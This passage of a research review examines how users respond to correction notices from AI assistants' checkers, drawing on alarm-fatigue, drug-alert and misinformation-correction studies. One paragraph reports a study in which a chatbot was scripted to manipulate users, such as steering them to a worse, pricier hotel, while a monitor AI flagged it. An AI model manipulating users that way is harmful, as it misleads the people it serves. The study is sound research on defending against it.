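But an alert that arrives while someone is busy can also get lost. In six of the VA investigations, the software removed a notice as soon as the doctor opened it, and doctors who were interrupted at that point lost track of the result. The same could happen to a chatbot user who taps a notification to clear the screen, intending to read it later. Keeping the correction visible after the first tap would prevent this with little downside.

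### Checks the user has to ask for

Some chatbots check an answer only when the user asks them to. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an option in Google's Gemini called "Double-check response", which is available for certain answers. Only after selecting it does a user see doubtful claims highlighted in red and accurate ones in green. The user can then click on a highlight to see the sources.

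Few people seem to check answers out of habit. In the experiment with 22 people, participants relied on the chatbot alone for 17 tasks and did any checking in only one of them. That participant asked the chatbot which studies supported its claim and reached the right answer. In a larger 2026 survey about factuality indicators, 14 of 1,000 users said they always verify.

The 17 tasks are a small sample, and the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. It also showed no source links, so participants couldn't check where its information came from. Checking the source of a web page was their most common check elsewhere, and they did it in 16 of the 26 tasks where they used only web search. One participant noticed that the chatbot gave no source, said that this made its answer impossible to verify, and trusted it anyway. People who doubted the chatbot may also have turned to web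 search, which would have taken them out of the chat-only group.

Optional checks are also weak because users decide whether to run them based on how sure they feel. Mayerhofer and colleagues found that people who used only the chatbot started out more confident than people who used both tools (3.5 against 2.2 on the seven-point scale). They found no such pattern for whether the first answer was correct. If the same holds for a double-check button, the people who skip it will be those who feel sure, including many who are wrong.

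Suppose, for illustration, that a checker catches 90% of the wrong answers it is run on, but users run it on only 5% of wrong answers. It would then catch 4.5% of all wrong answers, and even a perfect checker would catch only 5%.

More checking would not guarantee better answers, either. Across the 88 tasks in the experiment, using a verification tactic had almost no correlation (0.03) with answering correctly. People checked more on the hard questions, which would hide some of the benefit, but much of their checking was also superficial, such as a glance at a familiar web address, which counted as a verification tactic.

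Source links can help people who look at them. Law and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 90 people, on a chatbot's claims about website traffic, such as the share of shoppers who abandoned their carts. Some participants could hover over a number to see the steps that had produced it. In the experiment that included wrong claims, these participants rated those claims as less accurate than people who saw computer code or no explanation did. However, participants were asked to review the claims, so they had a reason to hover that ordinary readers may not have.

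### Retracted papers and the news about them

Scientific journals have long had to correct text that readers already have. A journal may retract, or formally withdraw, a paper because of misconduct or serious error. The retraction notice appears with the paper on the publisher's website, but news stories and social media posts about the findings stay as they were. Some reference-management programs alert researchers to retractions, but social media users have no equivalent.

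*Enable people to identify science news based on retracted articles* (Yaqub, Kay and Goldwater, 2023) describes a paper that linked the size of serving bowls to how much people eat. Five years after its retraction, people with scientific credentials were still posting the paper's claim to thousands of followers. The retraction was public, but readers had to leave the post and visit the journal to find it.

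Yaqub and colleagues tested the effect of placing the notice closer by showing 44 psychology students 12 health news posts, ten of them based on retracted papers. Half the students had a button under each post that revealed whether the journal had retracted the paper. These students opened the information for 91% of the posts, and it had a large effect. They gave posts about the Mediterranean diet an average credibility of 3.0 out of 10, compared with 6.3 among students without the button. One student with the button rated two posts against face masks at 9 out of 10 without opening the retraction information for either.

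Chatbot developers should expect a rate far below 91%. The students had just completed a tutorial on retraction and were asked to judge credibility. The designers had also put the button beside the "Like" and "Share" buttons, because earlier research had found that people often overlook Facebook's own information button. The chat-only tasks, where one in 17 involved any check, are probably a better guide to what people do when nobody has asked them to look for errors.

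The button's effect depended on what students knew. Before the tutorial, only 21 of the 44 could explain what a retraction means in science. With the button, students who had been able to explain it rated the diet posts at 1.6 on average, while those who couldn't define the word even in its everyday sense rated them at 4.4. Someone who opens a side panel and finds a sentence marked "ungrounded" may be just as unsure what that means.

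## False alarms and why people stop responding to warnings

Users who see and understand a correction notice still have to decide whether to act on it, and their decision depends partly on how often such notices are right. When few answers contain errors, most of a checker's warnings can be false alarms even if it classifies nine answers in ten correctly.

### How often a warning is right

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. The checker has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the wrong answers, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it leaves 90% of the right answers alone. It therefore flags 45 wrong answers and 95 right ones. Only 45 of the 140 warnings are right, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 32%. In general,

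PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

where the base rate is the share of answers that are wrong. False warnings outnumber true ones here because there are 19 right answers for every wrong one. Raising the specificity to 99% cuts the false warnings from 95 to about ten, and the predictive value rises to 83%. A checker that caught every wrong answer but kept a specificity of 90% would reach only 34%.

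The table gives the predictive value for a checker with 90% sensitivity.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Specificity 90% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% |

Improving an assistant can make a larger share of its warnings false, as the last row shows. If developers reduce the assistant's error rate to 1% but keep the same 90% specific checker, about eleven in twelve warnings will be false. The error rate also differs between topics, so even with the same checker, warnings about obscure drugs may be right far more often than warnings about capital cities.

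Users can also learn from the absence of a warning. In the first example, the checker leaves 860 answers unflagged and 855 of them are right, so an unflagged answer has a 99.4% chance of being right, compared with 95% for an unchecked one. With asynchronous verification, this higher figure applies only after the check has finished. For the first forty seconds, the man with the pill box sees no notice whether his answer is right or wrong, so the chance that it is right is still 95%.

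### When a warning is worth heeding

Heeding a warning pays when

PPV × loss avoided > cost of checking

When 32% of warnings are correct, checking one is worthwhile only if the loss from ignoring a correct warning is more than 3.1 times the burden of checking, compared with 1.2 times when 83% are correct.

The same warning can therefore be worth checking for one person and not for another. Suppose a novelist asks the assistant about labetalol because a character in her book takes it, and she gets the same wrong dose and the same notice as the man with the pill box. Either of them could settle the question with a five-minute call to a pharmacist. When 32% of warnings are right, the call is worthwhile if the mistake would cause more than about sixteen minutes of trouble, and a fivefold overdose plainly would. The novelist risks perhaps ten minutes answering a letter from a reader who is a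 nurse. Calling would save her an expected 3.2 minutes, less than the call takes, so she is right to ignore the notice. If 83% of warnings were right, the expected saving would be 8.3 minutes and she should call too.

Lateness also matters because only the loss a user can still avoid gives them a reason to act. Once the novel has gone to the printer, the novelist has no reason to act even on a notice that is certainly right.

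Some users will discard every flagged answer without checking it. With the first checker, they would throw away 95 right answers to get rid of 45 wrong ones, which makes sense only if wrong answers do much more harm than missing ones.

Almost no user knows what share of a checker's warnings are correct, so people have to estimate it from experience. Most research on how they do so comes from simulated control rooms and cockpits.

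### Crying wolf in the laboratory

Psychologists use the term "cry-wolf effect" for alarm fatigue caused by false alarms. They distinguish two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance is acting when a warning sounds, and reliance is carrying on as normal when none does. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance, and problems the system misses should reduce reliance.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so a student whose alarms were true a quarter of the time answered roughly a quarter of them. The rest responded to all of the alarms or to none.

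Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms leads to avoidable mistakes. If 75% of alarms are true and a person answers a random 75% of them, the person makes the right decision 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Answering every alarm would be right 75% of the time. If only 25% of alarms are true, ignoring them all is better, as long as a missed problem does no more harm than a needless response.

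If users of AI assistants also match their response rate to the share of warnings that are right, a checker that flags fewer wrong answers may lead to more corrections. The first checker flags 45 wrong answers, and users who heed 32% of its warnings would catch about 14. A stricter checker, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%, flags only 30 wrong answers, but 76% of its warnings are right, and users who heed that share would catch about 23.

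People respond very differently to alarms when they can check whether they are true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system inspected containers and showed a red light when one seemed faulty. Participants also did arithmetic to order supplies. The researchers kept the system's sensitivity and specificity constant and varied only how many containers were faulty, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true.

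In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. By the second round, the group whose alarms were true 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them, while the 70% and 90% groups responded to nearly all. Among the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. Unlike Bliss and colleagues' students, most participants across the five groups chose an all-or-nothing strategy. They had practised for 100 rounds, with a buzzer after each mistake, and had then seen the system's exact error rates, which may have made the better strategy easier to find.

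In the second experiment, participants could open an image of the container, which took about eight seconds and always showed whether the alarm was correct. The cry-wolf effect nearly vanished. Even when 90% of alarms were false, people checked most of them, and they made the right decision about 98% of the time. Groups with more trustworthy alarms did worse, at 82% and 87%, because they often acted without checking.

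Those checks left less time for the arithmetic. In the groups with mostly false alarms, participants placed about 61 correct orders per round, compared with 75 when no check was available. The scoring allows a rough test of the heeding rule. A check that revealed a true alarm improved the score by four points, because it turned a loss of two into a gain of two. Spending eight seconds away from the arithmetic lowered the score by about 1.1 points. Checking therefore improved the score overall only if nearly 30% or more of alarms were true, so the group in which 10% were true checked far too much. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may feel worse about wrongly ignoring an alarm than about wrongly obeying one.

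Lengthening the check from eight seconds to 14 changed little, but giving participants a third task had a larger effect. With the third task, people whose alarms were true 10% of the time ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. When 30% of alarms were true, checking remained the most common response even with the third task. For an AI assistant, this suggests putting the evidence one tap away from the warning, though a source passage seldom settles a question as clearly as the image did.

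### Whether false alarms also damage reliance

False alarms may do harm even when the alarm is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to use a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge for failures. One group had no aid, one had a perfect alarm, one had an alarm that missed most failures, and one had an alarm that caught every failure but also gave false alarms, so 56% of its alarms were true.

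The students with false alarms took 1.9 seconds on average to report a failure, compared with 0.8 seconds for those with no alarm. They eventually agreed with 93% of the true alarms and only 35% of the false ones, so they were probably double-checking the gauge each time. Their joystick control was also worse than that of the unaided group, even when the alarm was silent. They seem to have stopped trusting the silence as well, although this alarm never missed a failure. Misses, by contrast, reduced reliance but not compliance.

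Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover from false alarms to reliance, but they had not designed their experiments to detect it. The study by Dixon and colleagues had about eight students per group, so it can't settle the question either. If the spillover is real, users who receive many false corrections may begin to double-check unflagged answers. That would take extra time, but they would also catch some errors that the checker missed.

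A moderate number of false alarms can be worth accepting. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe tested two groups of 12 student pilots who had to steer and watch for collisions at the same time. One group's alert system made as many false alarms as misses, while the other's made four false alarms for every miss. Pilots in the second group were about a second slower in some conditions, but they told real conflicts from harmless traffic much more accurately and steered better.

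About 70% of the alerts in the second group were true, which is high compared with real alarm systems. Wickens and Colcombe warn that where dangerous events are rare, the share of true alerts may fall well below 50% and the cry-wolf effect may grow. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, a checker would need a specificity of about 98% for 70% of its alerts to be true.

### Alarms that sound all day

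Hospital monitors often give false alarms. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm for 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors produced 187 audible alarms per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms that signalled one of six serious heart-rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false.

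The share of alarms that were false varied widely by type. About 97% of alarms for one kind of abnormally slow rhythm were false, compared with 67% for a stopped heart and 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. A nurse who knew only the average would greatly underestimate how often ventricular fibrillation alarms are real.

One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms that the nurses examined. This patient's heart signal was weak at most of the electrodes, and the software did not use the one where it was strong enough. The overall figure is therefore less representative of a typical patient than it seems. A few users with unusual questions could distort a checker's record in the same way, for example if its reference material covered their subject badly.

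Even a true alarm may call for no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, only 12 were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. These figures exclude one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. A checker that correctly reports trivial errors, such as a misspelt name, may wear out its users just as false alarms do. If so, the predictive value in the heeding rule should count only the warnings that matter.

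Drew and colleagues did not measure how staff responded, so their figures show a cause of alarm fatigue but not the fatigue itself. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months but could not tell which were true. About 85% were technical alarms, for faults such as a loose sensor. In the two busier departments, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average.

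Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. Part of that gap exists because a low-severity alarm stops by itself if the patient's readings return to normal, while someone has to go to the bedside to stop a high-severity one. Additional alarms had little effect on how quickly staff responded to high-severity ones. It took 128 more alarms an hour to slow the median response by one second. For low-severity alarms, about five more an hour had the same effect.

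In interviews, some staff said that the constant alarms delayed their responses, and one nurse compared them to the boy who cried wolf. Others believed that colleagues still reacted quickly to the most serious alarms, which fits the timings. People who tire of alarms may stay alert to the ones that sound urgent if the system uses that sound only for urgent cases. When a checker uses the same icon for a wrong release date and a wrong dose, users can't tell from the icon which error is more serious.

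### How many ignored warnings deserved it

Drug alerts are a closer match for a corrected answer, because they flag a possible problem with something specific the doctor is about to do. The software warns, for instance, that a patient is allergic to the drug on the screen, and the doctor either changes the prescription or overrides the alert. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier review that found clinicians override between 49% and 96% of such alerts.

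Those percentages include alerts that doctors were right to override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in many of which pharmacists or doctors judged the overrides afterward. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. It was never below 63% for allergy alerts, but ranged from zero to 95% for alerts about harmful drug interactions.

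Judges within the same study agreed closely, so most of the spread probably comes from differences between hospitals, alert systems and the criteria for an appropriate override. An alert can also be useful even when overriding it is appropriate. A common acceptable reason was that the doctor would monitor the patient, and some doctors may have decided to do so because of the alert.

At one medical centre in the review, doctors overrode 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers found 84.5% of those overrides appropriate. Out of 100 alerts, doctors accepted about four, rightly overrode 81 and wrongly overrode 15. Even if they were right to accept all four, they heeded only about a fifth of the alerts that mattered. The two percentages need to be read together, because the override rate alone would suggest that doctors ignored nearly everything, and the appropriateness rate alone that they were nearly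 always right.

Five of the 23 studies looked at harm from drugs, and Poly and colleagues report that inappropriate overrides increased it in all five. Likewise, a developer who logs how often users dismiss corrections would need to know which corrections were right before calling the dismissals a problem.

### Overload or desensitization

Alarm fatigue has at least two possible explanations, and they call for different remedies. If the cause is overload, people receive too much information to pick out the useful warnings, so developers should send fewer useless ones. If the cause is desensitization, any warning loses its effect as people get used to it, so developers should retire old warnings or change how they look.

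Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations with records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. Between 2010 and mid-2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders (for example, to offer a vaccine) and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

The results fit the overload explanation better. Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder, so an acceptance rate of 20% would fall to 14%. More than a quarter of reminders repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year, and each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats went with a 10% fall in acceptance. The number of patients or visits made no difference, so how busy clinicians were does not explain the pattern.

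To test for desensitization, the researchers looked for reminders that drew a strong response at first and a weaker one later. Only six new reminders had enough data, and the response peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a reminder about flu vaccination for older patients. By late in the season, many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

This is weak evidence against desensitization. The clinicians already received thousands of reminders a year, so they may have grown used to them before the six new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also treated repeated reminders as a sign of useless information, but repetition is what should cause desensitization. In an earlier trial that they cite, doctors' responses to an alert about recruiting patients for research did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

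Clinicians were nearly twice as likely to accept reminders for each additional drug alert they received per visit, which does not fit a simple overload explanation. This may be because patients who take many drugs also need more of the care that the reminders recommend, but the records were not enough to confirm this.

A third possibility is that clinicians, like people in the laboratory, learned how rarely the alerts were useful and responded accordingly. When clinicians had already overridden a reminder for a patient, they overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. That looks more like consistency than exhaustion, since a doctor who has judged an alert irrelevant to a patient has little reason to reconsider. Learning and overload are both reasons to remove useless alerts, and after one children's hospital did so, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to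 86%.

### What a single false alarm does to trust

One false alarm may be enough to damage trust, although fatigue takes many warnings to develop. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images, each with an AI system's verdict. Participants imagined being either soldiers looking for security threats or moderators protecting children on social media. For most of them, the system made one mistake, which was always to label something harmless as dangerous. The mistake was either mild or severe and came first, last or somewhere in between.

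Trust was lowest when a severe mistake came last, averaging 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 when the last mistake was mild. The pairwise differences were statistically significant only in the military setting, but with about 23 people in each of the 16 groups, the study could have missed real differences in the social media setting. Participants rated their trust immediately after the final image, so a mistake there was fresh in their minds and no later correct answers could restore their trust.

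Freel and colleagues measured participants' self-reported trust, not whether they would have acted on the next verdict. Participants could also see that the harmless object was harmless. A user who receives a false correction about labetalol can't see that it is false, so they may keep trusting the checker until they call the pharmacist. People who check warnings carefully will then be the first to learn how unreliable the warnings are.

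### How a chatbot user differs

A chatbot user would receive far fewer warnings than an intensive care nurse. Someone who asks an assistant ten questions a day, with the first checker running, would receive about 1.4 warnings a day, one of them false. With a specificity of 99%, a warning would arrive about every other day and a false one every ten or eleven days. A single checker is therefore unlikely to overload anyone, though its warnings would compete for attention with the other notifications on the user's phone.

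Rare warnings also give users little chance to learn how reliable the warnings are. Manzey and colleagues' participants had a hundred practice rounds with immediate feedback, but a chatbot user who dismisses a warning usually never finds out whether it was right. A user who investigates only the first two warnings from a checker with a predictive value of 83% has about a 3% chance of finding both false, which might lead them to ignore the checker for good. With a predictive value of 32%, that chance is 46%.

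Manzey and colleagues recommend that organizations order staff to respond to every alarm when misses are very harmful and nobody can verify an alarm, as airlines do with collision warnings. Nobody can order chatbot users to respond to corrections, and users can switch the notices off.

The closest evidence about chatbot users comes from *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 150 people were asked to plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by praising a hotel that was more expensive and worse rated than its neighbour. For some participants, a separate AI system monitored the chat. When it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog beside the conversation barked and displayed a question that the participant could dismiss.

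This group saw about 13 alerts each from the monitor, of which roughly four were false when measured against the researchers' script, a predictive value of about 68%. The alerts still reduced the chatbot's influence. Participants who could dismiss them followed the chatbot's steering 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% in a group with no monitor, and only 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50%.

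These alerts warned of manipulation, not factual errors, and appeared before the participant made the choice, so they were separate but not late. Each group had only 30 people, and each person used the monitor for a single session of well under an hour, which was too short to show a cry-wolf effect that takes weeks to develop.

Another group had to type a reply to every alert, including the false ones, before continuing. These participants followed the steering 63.0% of the time, which was not reliably different from the rate with no monitor or with alerts people could dismiss. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the required reply to work best because it forced people to think. In terms of the heeding rule, it made every alert take more effort without making any of them more likely to be right.

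## Why a corrected claim keeps its influence on reasoning

Some users read a correction, believe it, and still reason from the wrong answer. The man with the pill box might learn that the starting dose of labetalol is 100 mg, not 500 mg, but keep suspecting that his mother's doctor has been giving her too little. Psychologists have studied this "continued influence effect" since the 1980s, mostly by asking students or paid volunteers to read invented news reports in which a later message corrects an earlier one. These experiments did not involve AI assistants, but most participants remember the correction, so the results show how people reason after they have taken a correction in.

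### The warehouse fire

The best-known of these reports describes a fire at a stationery warehouse. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow used it in a 1988 experiment, and Johnson and Seifert of the University of Michigan then adapted it for a series of studies. Psychologists usually cite these studies from a 1994 article. In an early version, described in *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), Johnson and Seifert gave 64 students a booklet of 13 short messages, one to a page, and told them not to turn back.

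In the messages, a fire captain suspects a short circuit in the wiring of a closet. In the fifth message, a police investigator passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. Other messages mention oily smoke, explosions, and two firefighters who breathed toxic fumes. The investigator later corrects the claim and reports that the closet was empty. One group read the correction immediately after the claim, and another read it near the end, as message 12. A third group never saw the claim and read in the fifth message that the closet was empty.

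The students first wrote down what they remembered. After ten minutes on an unrelated task, they answered ten questions about stated facts and ten that required an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. Finally, they answered two questions about whether they had noticed a correction. Without knowing which booklet each student had read, a coder counted the inferences that were consistent with a fire caused by carelessly stored paint and gas.

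Students who read the correction immediately made 4.0 such inferences on average, and those who read it late made 3.5, not a significant difference. Students who never saw the claim made 1.3. Some people will guess at careless storage without prompting, so only the excess over 1.3 counts as the claim's influence. Forgetting does not explain that excess, because everyone in the late group and 91% of the immediate group recalled the correction, and leaving out the few who didn't gave the same pattern.

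People can also use a claim without endorsing it. In the first of two experiments in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993), about 65% of the 61 students mentioned the paint or gas at least once without adding that it was not there. Only 13% blamed either one when asked what was responsible for the fire, although about a third had read the claim with no correction. Part of that gap arose because the story also offered faulty wiring as a cause. Still, if a developer asked users whether they believed an answer that had since been corrected, some might say no while still relying on it.

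### Why the old claim survives

In the 1993 experiment, the paint influenced people's reasoning when it could explain the fire. To test whether simply hearing about the materials was enough, Johnson and Seifert gave one group a version in which the alarm was raised by the manager of a shop across the street that sold oil paint and gas cylinders. Later, 80% of this group remembered what the shop sold, but the group averaged only 1.1 inferences about paint and gas. Students who had read that the materials were in the closet averaged 3.4 if they then read the correction and 3.9 if they read no correction.

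This result supports the idea that corrections leave a gap in readers' mental model of an event, their connected picture of what happened and why. If readers remove the paint from the model, nothing in it explains the smoke and explosions. Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues (2021) report in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* that some researchers think readers prefer a complete model with a false part to a model with a gap. If they are right, claims that explain little should be easy to correct, and supplying a new cause should remove the old one's influence.

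Another explanation concerns how people retrieve memories. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the claim and its correction both remain in memory. A question about toxic fumes quickly brings the paint to mind because it is familiar, but remembering that the claim was false takes slower, deliberate effort, which can fail. This account is compatible with people's high recall of the correction, because a question about corrections reminds them that there was one, while a question about fumes does not. On this account, a new cause should weaken the old claim by competing with it, but should not erase it.

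A third account is that people learn the correction as an isolated fact and fail to integrate it into the model they have built. In one version, people have already drawn conclusions from the claim before the correction arrives, and they would have to find and undo each one. An immediate correction should then work better, because it leaves little time to draw conclusions, but in the 1992 experiment it did not. The immediate group read about the smoke and explosions only after learning that the closet was empty, so they probably went back to the withdrawn claim to explain these later reports.

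People could instead be failing to connect the correction to the right part of their mental model. On this account, as Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) describe it in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, people can correct the specific fact but not the model around it unless they have another explanation to use. This overlaps heavily with the idea of a gap, but it also implies that a correction should identify exactly what needs replacing.

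The newest account concerns the conclusions people draw from a claim. Someone who reads that a man committed fraud may infer that he is dishonest. A correction withdraws the fraud claim but does not state that he is honest. Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, call such conclusions higher-order inferences and predicted that corrections would reduce them less than belief in the claim. They tested this in two studies, one with 263 American adults and one with 429 Dutch adults. In the first, participants read a news article about an invented fraud, and half then read a correction. Both studies confirmed the prediction, and in the second the pattern held across several correction formats.

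On this account, the notice about labetalol may correct the dose without removing the suspicion that the doctor is undertreating the man's mother. According to VU Amsterdam, van Huijstee's research found that negative misinformation, such as a false accusation, appears harder to correct than positive misinformation.

Other research on impressions of people is less consistent. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, ran three experiments in which participants read 27 statements about a fictitious man called John. Most were neutral, but one described serious misconduct, such as an affair with his best friend's wife. Some participants later read a retraction. In one experiment, they still thought worse of John than people who never read the accusation. In the other two, they discounted the accusation fully.

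Those two results are hard to explain with the higher-order account, which predicts that inferred judgements, such as a low opinion of John, should survive a correction. They may fit the gap account better, since people can form an impression of a stranger without explaining any event. But Mickelberg and colleagues had tried to give the accusation an explanatory role by adding a related detail, such as a visit to a marriage therapist. Each experiment also used a different accusation, so the accusation's content may matter in ways that none of the accounts describes.

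### What a replacement explanation does

In the second 1993 experiment, Johnson and Seifert tested whether giving people another cause for the fire would reduce the influence of the corrected claim. They divided 81 students into four groups and gave two of the groups evidence of arson, including petrol-soaked rags near the stored paper. The table shows the average number of responses of each kind.

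| What the group read | Inferences about paint and gas | Inferences about arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim, with no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| The claim and a plain correction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| The claim, a correction and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Evidence of arson, without the claim | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The plain correction had almost no effect. Adding evidence of arson reduced inferences about paint and gas from 4.14 to 2.60, close to the 2.10 in the group that never saw the claim. Relative to that group, the new cause removed about three quarters of the influence that remained after the plain correction. The gap account predicts this drop.

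It explains the last column less easily. Students who had a better explanation still mentioned the paint or gas 3.25 times on average, about eleven times as often as those who had never read about it. This fits the retrieval account, in which the old claim stays in memory and keeps coming to mind. However, the count includes students' free summaries of the reports, and some students may have mentioned the paint there because it was part of the story, not because they were reasoning from a false belief.

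Retrieval alone can't explain the results either. Only 75% of the students who received the correction with the arson evidence recalled the correction, compared with 95% of those who received it alone. Yet the first group relied less on the original claim, so learning of a new cause seems to have reduced their reliance more than remembering that the old one was false.

Later studies have usually found that supplying a replacement for a false claim reduces the claim's influence but does not eliminate it. Kan and colleagues describe the near-complete success in Johnson and Seifert's inference scores as more the exception than the rule. In Kan and colleagues' own three studies, an alternative explanation consistently reduced the false claim's influence. Under some conditions, people who read a correction that both repeated the claim to reject it and supplied an alternative were influenced no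 more than people who had never read the claim. On one measure, people whose correction did neither referred to the claim as often as people who read no correction. These results support the integration account, because the most successful corrections specified both what to remove and what to replace it with.

The benefit of an alternative explanation doesn't appear in every experiment. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* includes an online repeat of the arson experiment with 78 Americans. A plain correction clearly reduced references to the paint and gas, but the study could not determine whether adding arson as the explanation helped further. The two corrected groups had only 21 and 25 people, too few to rule out a useful benefit. The study also had no group that never saw the claim, so it measured how much the corrections helped but not how much of the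 claim's influence remained.

An alternative explanation may work best when it contradicts the conclusions people have drawn. Evidence of arson supplies a different cause for the fire and also makes careless storage a less natural explanation. If the higher-order account is right, an alternative cause that did not challenge the accusation of carelessness should reduce the original claim's influence less, but the warehouse experiments did not separate these two effects.

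### When the correction itself seems doubtful

Some continued influence may be reasonable. Paint and gas cylinders would explain oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes better than a warehouse full of envelopes would, so a careful reader might conclude that the investigator's first report was right and the second was wrong. That conclusion would explain why the reader still mentioned paint, with no need for any of the memory accounts.

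If people keep using a corrected claim because they don't know which report to believe, learning why the first was wrong should help. Connor Desai and Reimers tested this with 365 people. They presented the fire as a series of tweets and rewrote the surrounding details to point less strongly towards the paint. Some participants read a plain correction, some read that the original report was an honest mistake, and others read that it was a deliberate lie.

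All three corrections reduced references to the claim, but explaining the source of the error did not detectably improve the correction. A second experiment, which added a story about a van crash, had the same result. Uncertainty about the two reports is therefore a less likely reason for the claim's continued influence, though participants may not have believed the explanations for the error either.

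Explaining what really caused the fire gives readers something to replace the false claim with, while explaining how the mistake happened does not. Van Huijstee's thesis, *As a matter of fact, facts don't always matter*, recommends explanatory corrections because they can help people update their mental representations. For an AI assistant, that probably means explaining the right answer, since a note that the model misread a document would tell the user only where the error came from.

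### How much influence remains

Studies of corrections measure two things: how much a correction reduces belief in a false claim, and how much of the claim's influence remains. Suppose people who have never heard a claim rate its truth at 20 out of 100, people who have heard it rate it at 80, and people who have heard both the claim and a correction rate it at 50. The correction effect is the 30-point fall from 80 to 50. The persistence effect is the remaining 30-point difference between 50 and 20.

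Walter and Tukachinsky estimated how much misinformation continues to influence people after it is corrected, using 32 studies with 6,527 participants. The average correlation was r = –.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, where zero would mean that corrections had completely removed the influence. If beliefs follow a bell curve, about 54% of people who had read a claim and its correction would hold the false belief more strongly than the average person who had never read the claim, compared with 50% if no influence remained. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = .045).

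*Debunking* (2017), a meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues with 6,878 participants, reported much larger effects, measured as the difference between groups in standard deviations (d). False claims shifted beliefs by 2.41 to 3.08, corrections shifted them back by 1.14 to 1.33, and the remaining influence was 0.75 to 1.06. On the same bell-curve assumption, 77% to 86% of corrected people would believe the false claim more strongly than the average person who never read it.

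Differences between the experiments probably explain some of the disagreement. If a claim moves beliefs by two or three standard deviations, a large effect can remain even after a correction succeeds. Shifts that large are easiest to produce with invented events, because participants know only what the researcher has written about them. In Chan and colleagues' analysis, about a third of the original shift remained, though this is only a rough comparison of averages. A user who asks about an unfamiliar drug may resemble the participants in experiments with invented events more than a user with firm views on the subject does.

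Chan and colleagues also found that misinformation persisted more strongly, and corrections worked less well, when people had generated reasons to support the false claim. Detailed corrections were associated with larger correction effects but also with more persistent misinformation. These patterns across studies do not show that detail is harmful. Researchers may, for example, have written more detailed corrections for claims that were harder to correct. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, still advises explaining in detail why a claim is wrong.

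### The dispute over corrections of science misinformation

The difference between the two effects was the subject of a public dispute in 2025. In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín had published a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* of false claims about science. They wrote in the abstract that attempts to debunk such claims were, on average, unsuccessful. After they corrected some coding errors, the overall estimate was d = 0.11, which was not significantly different from zero.

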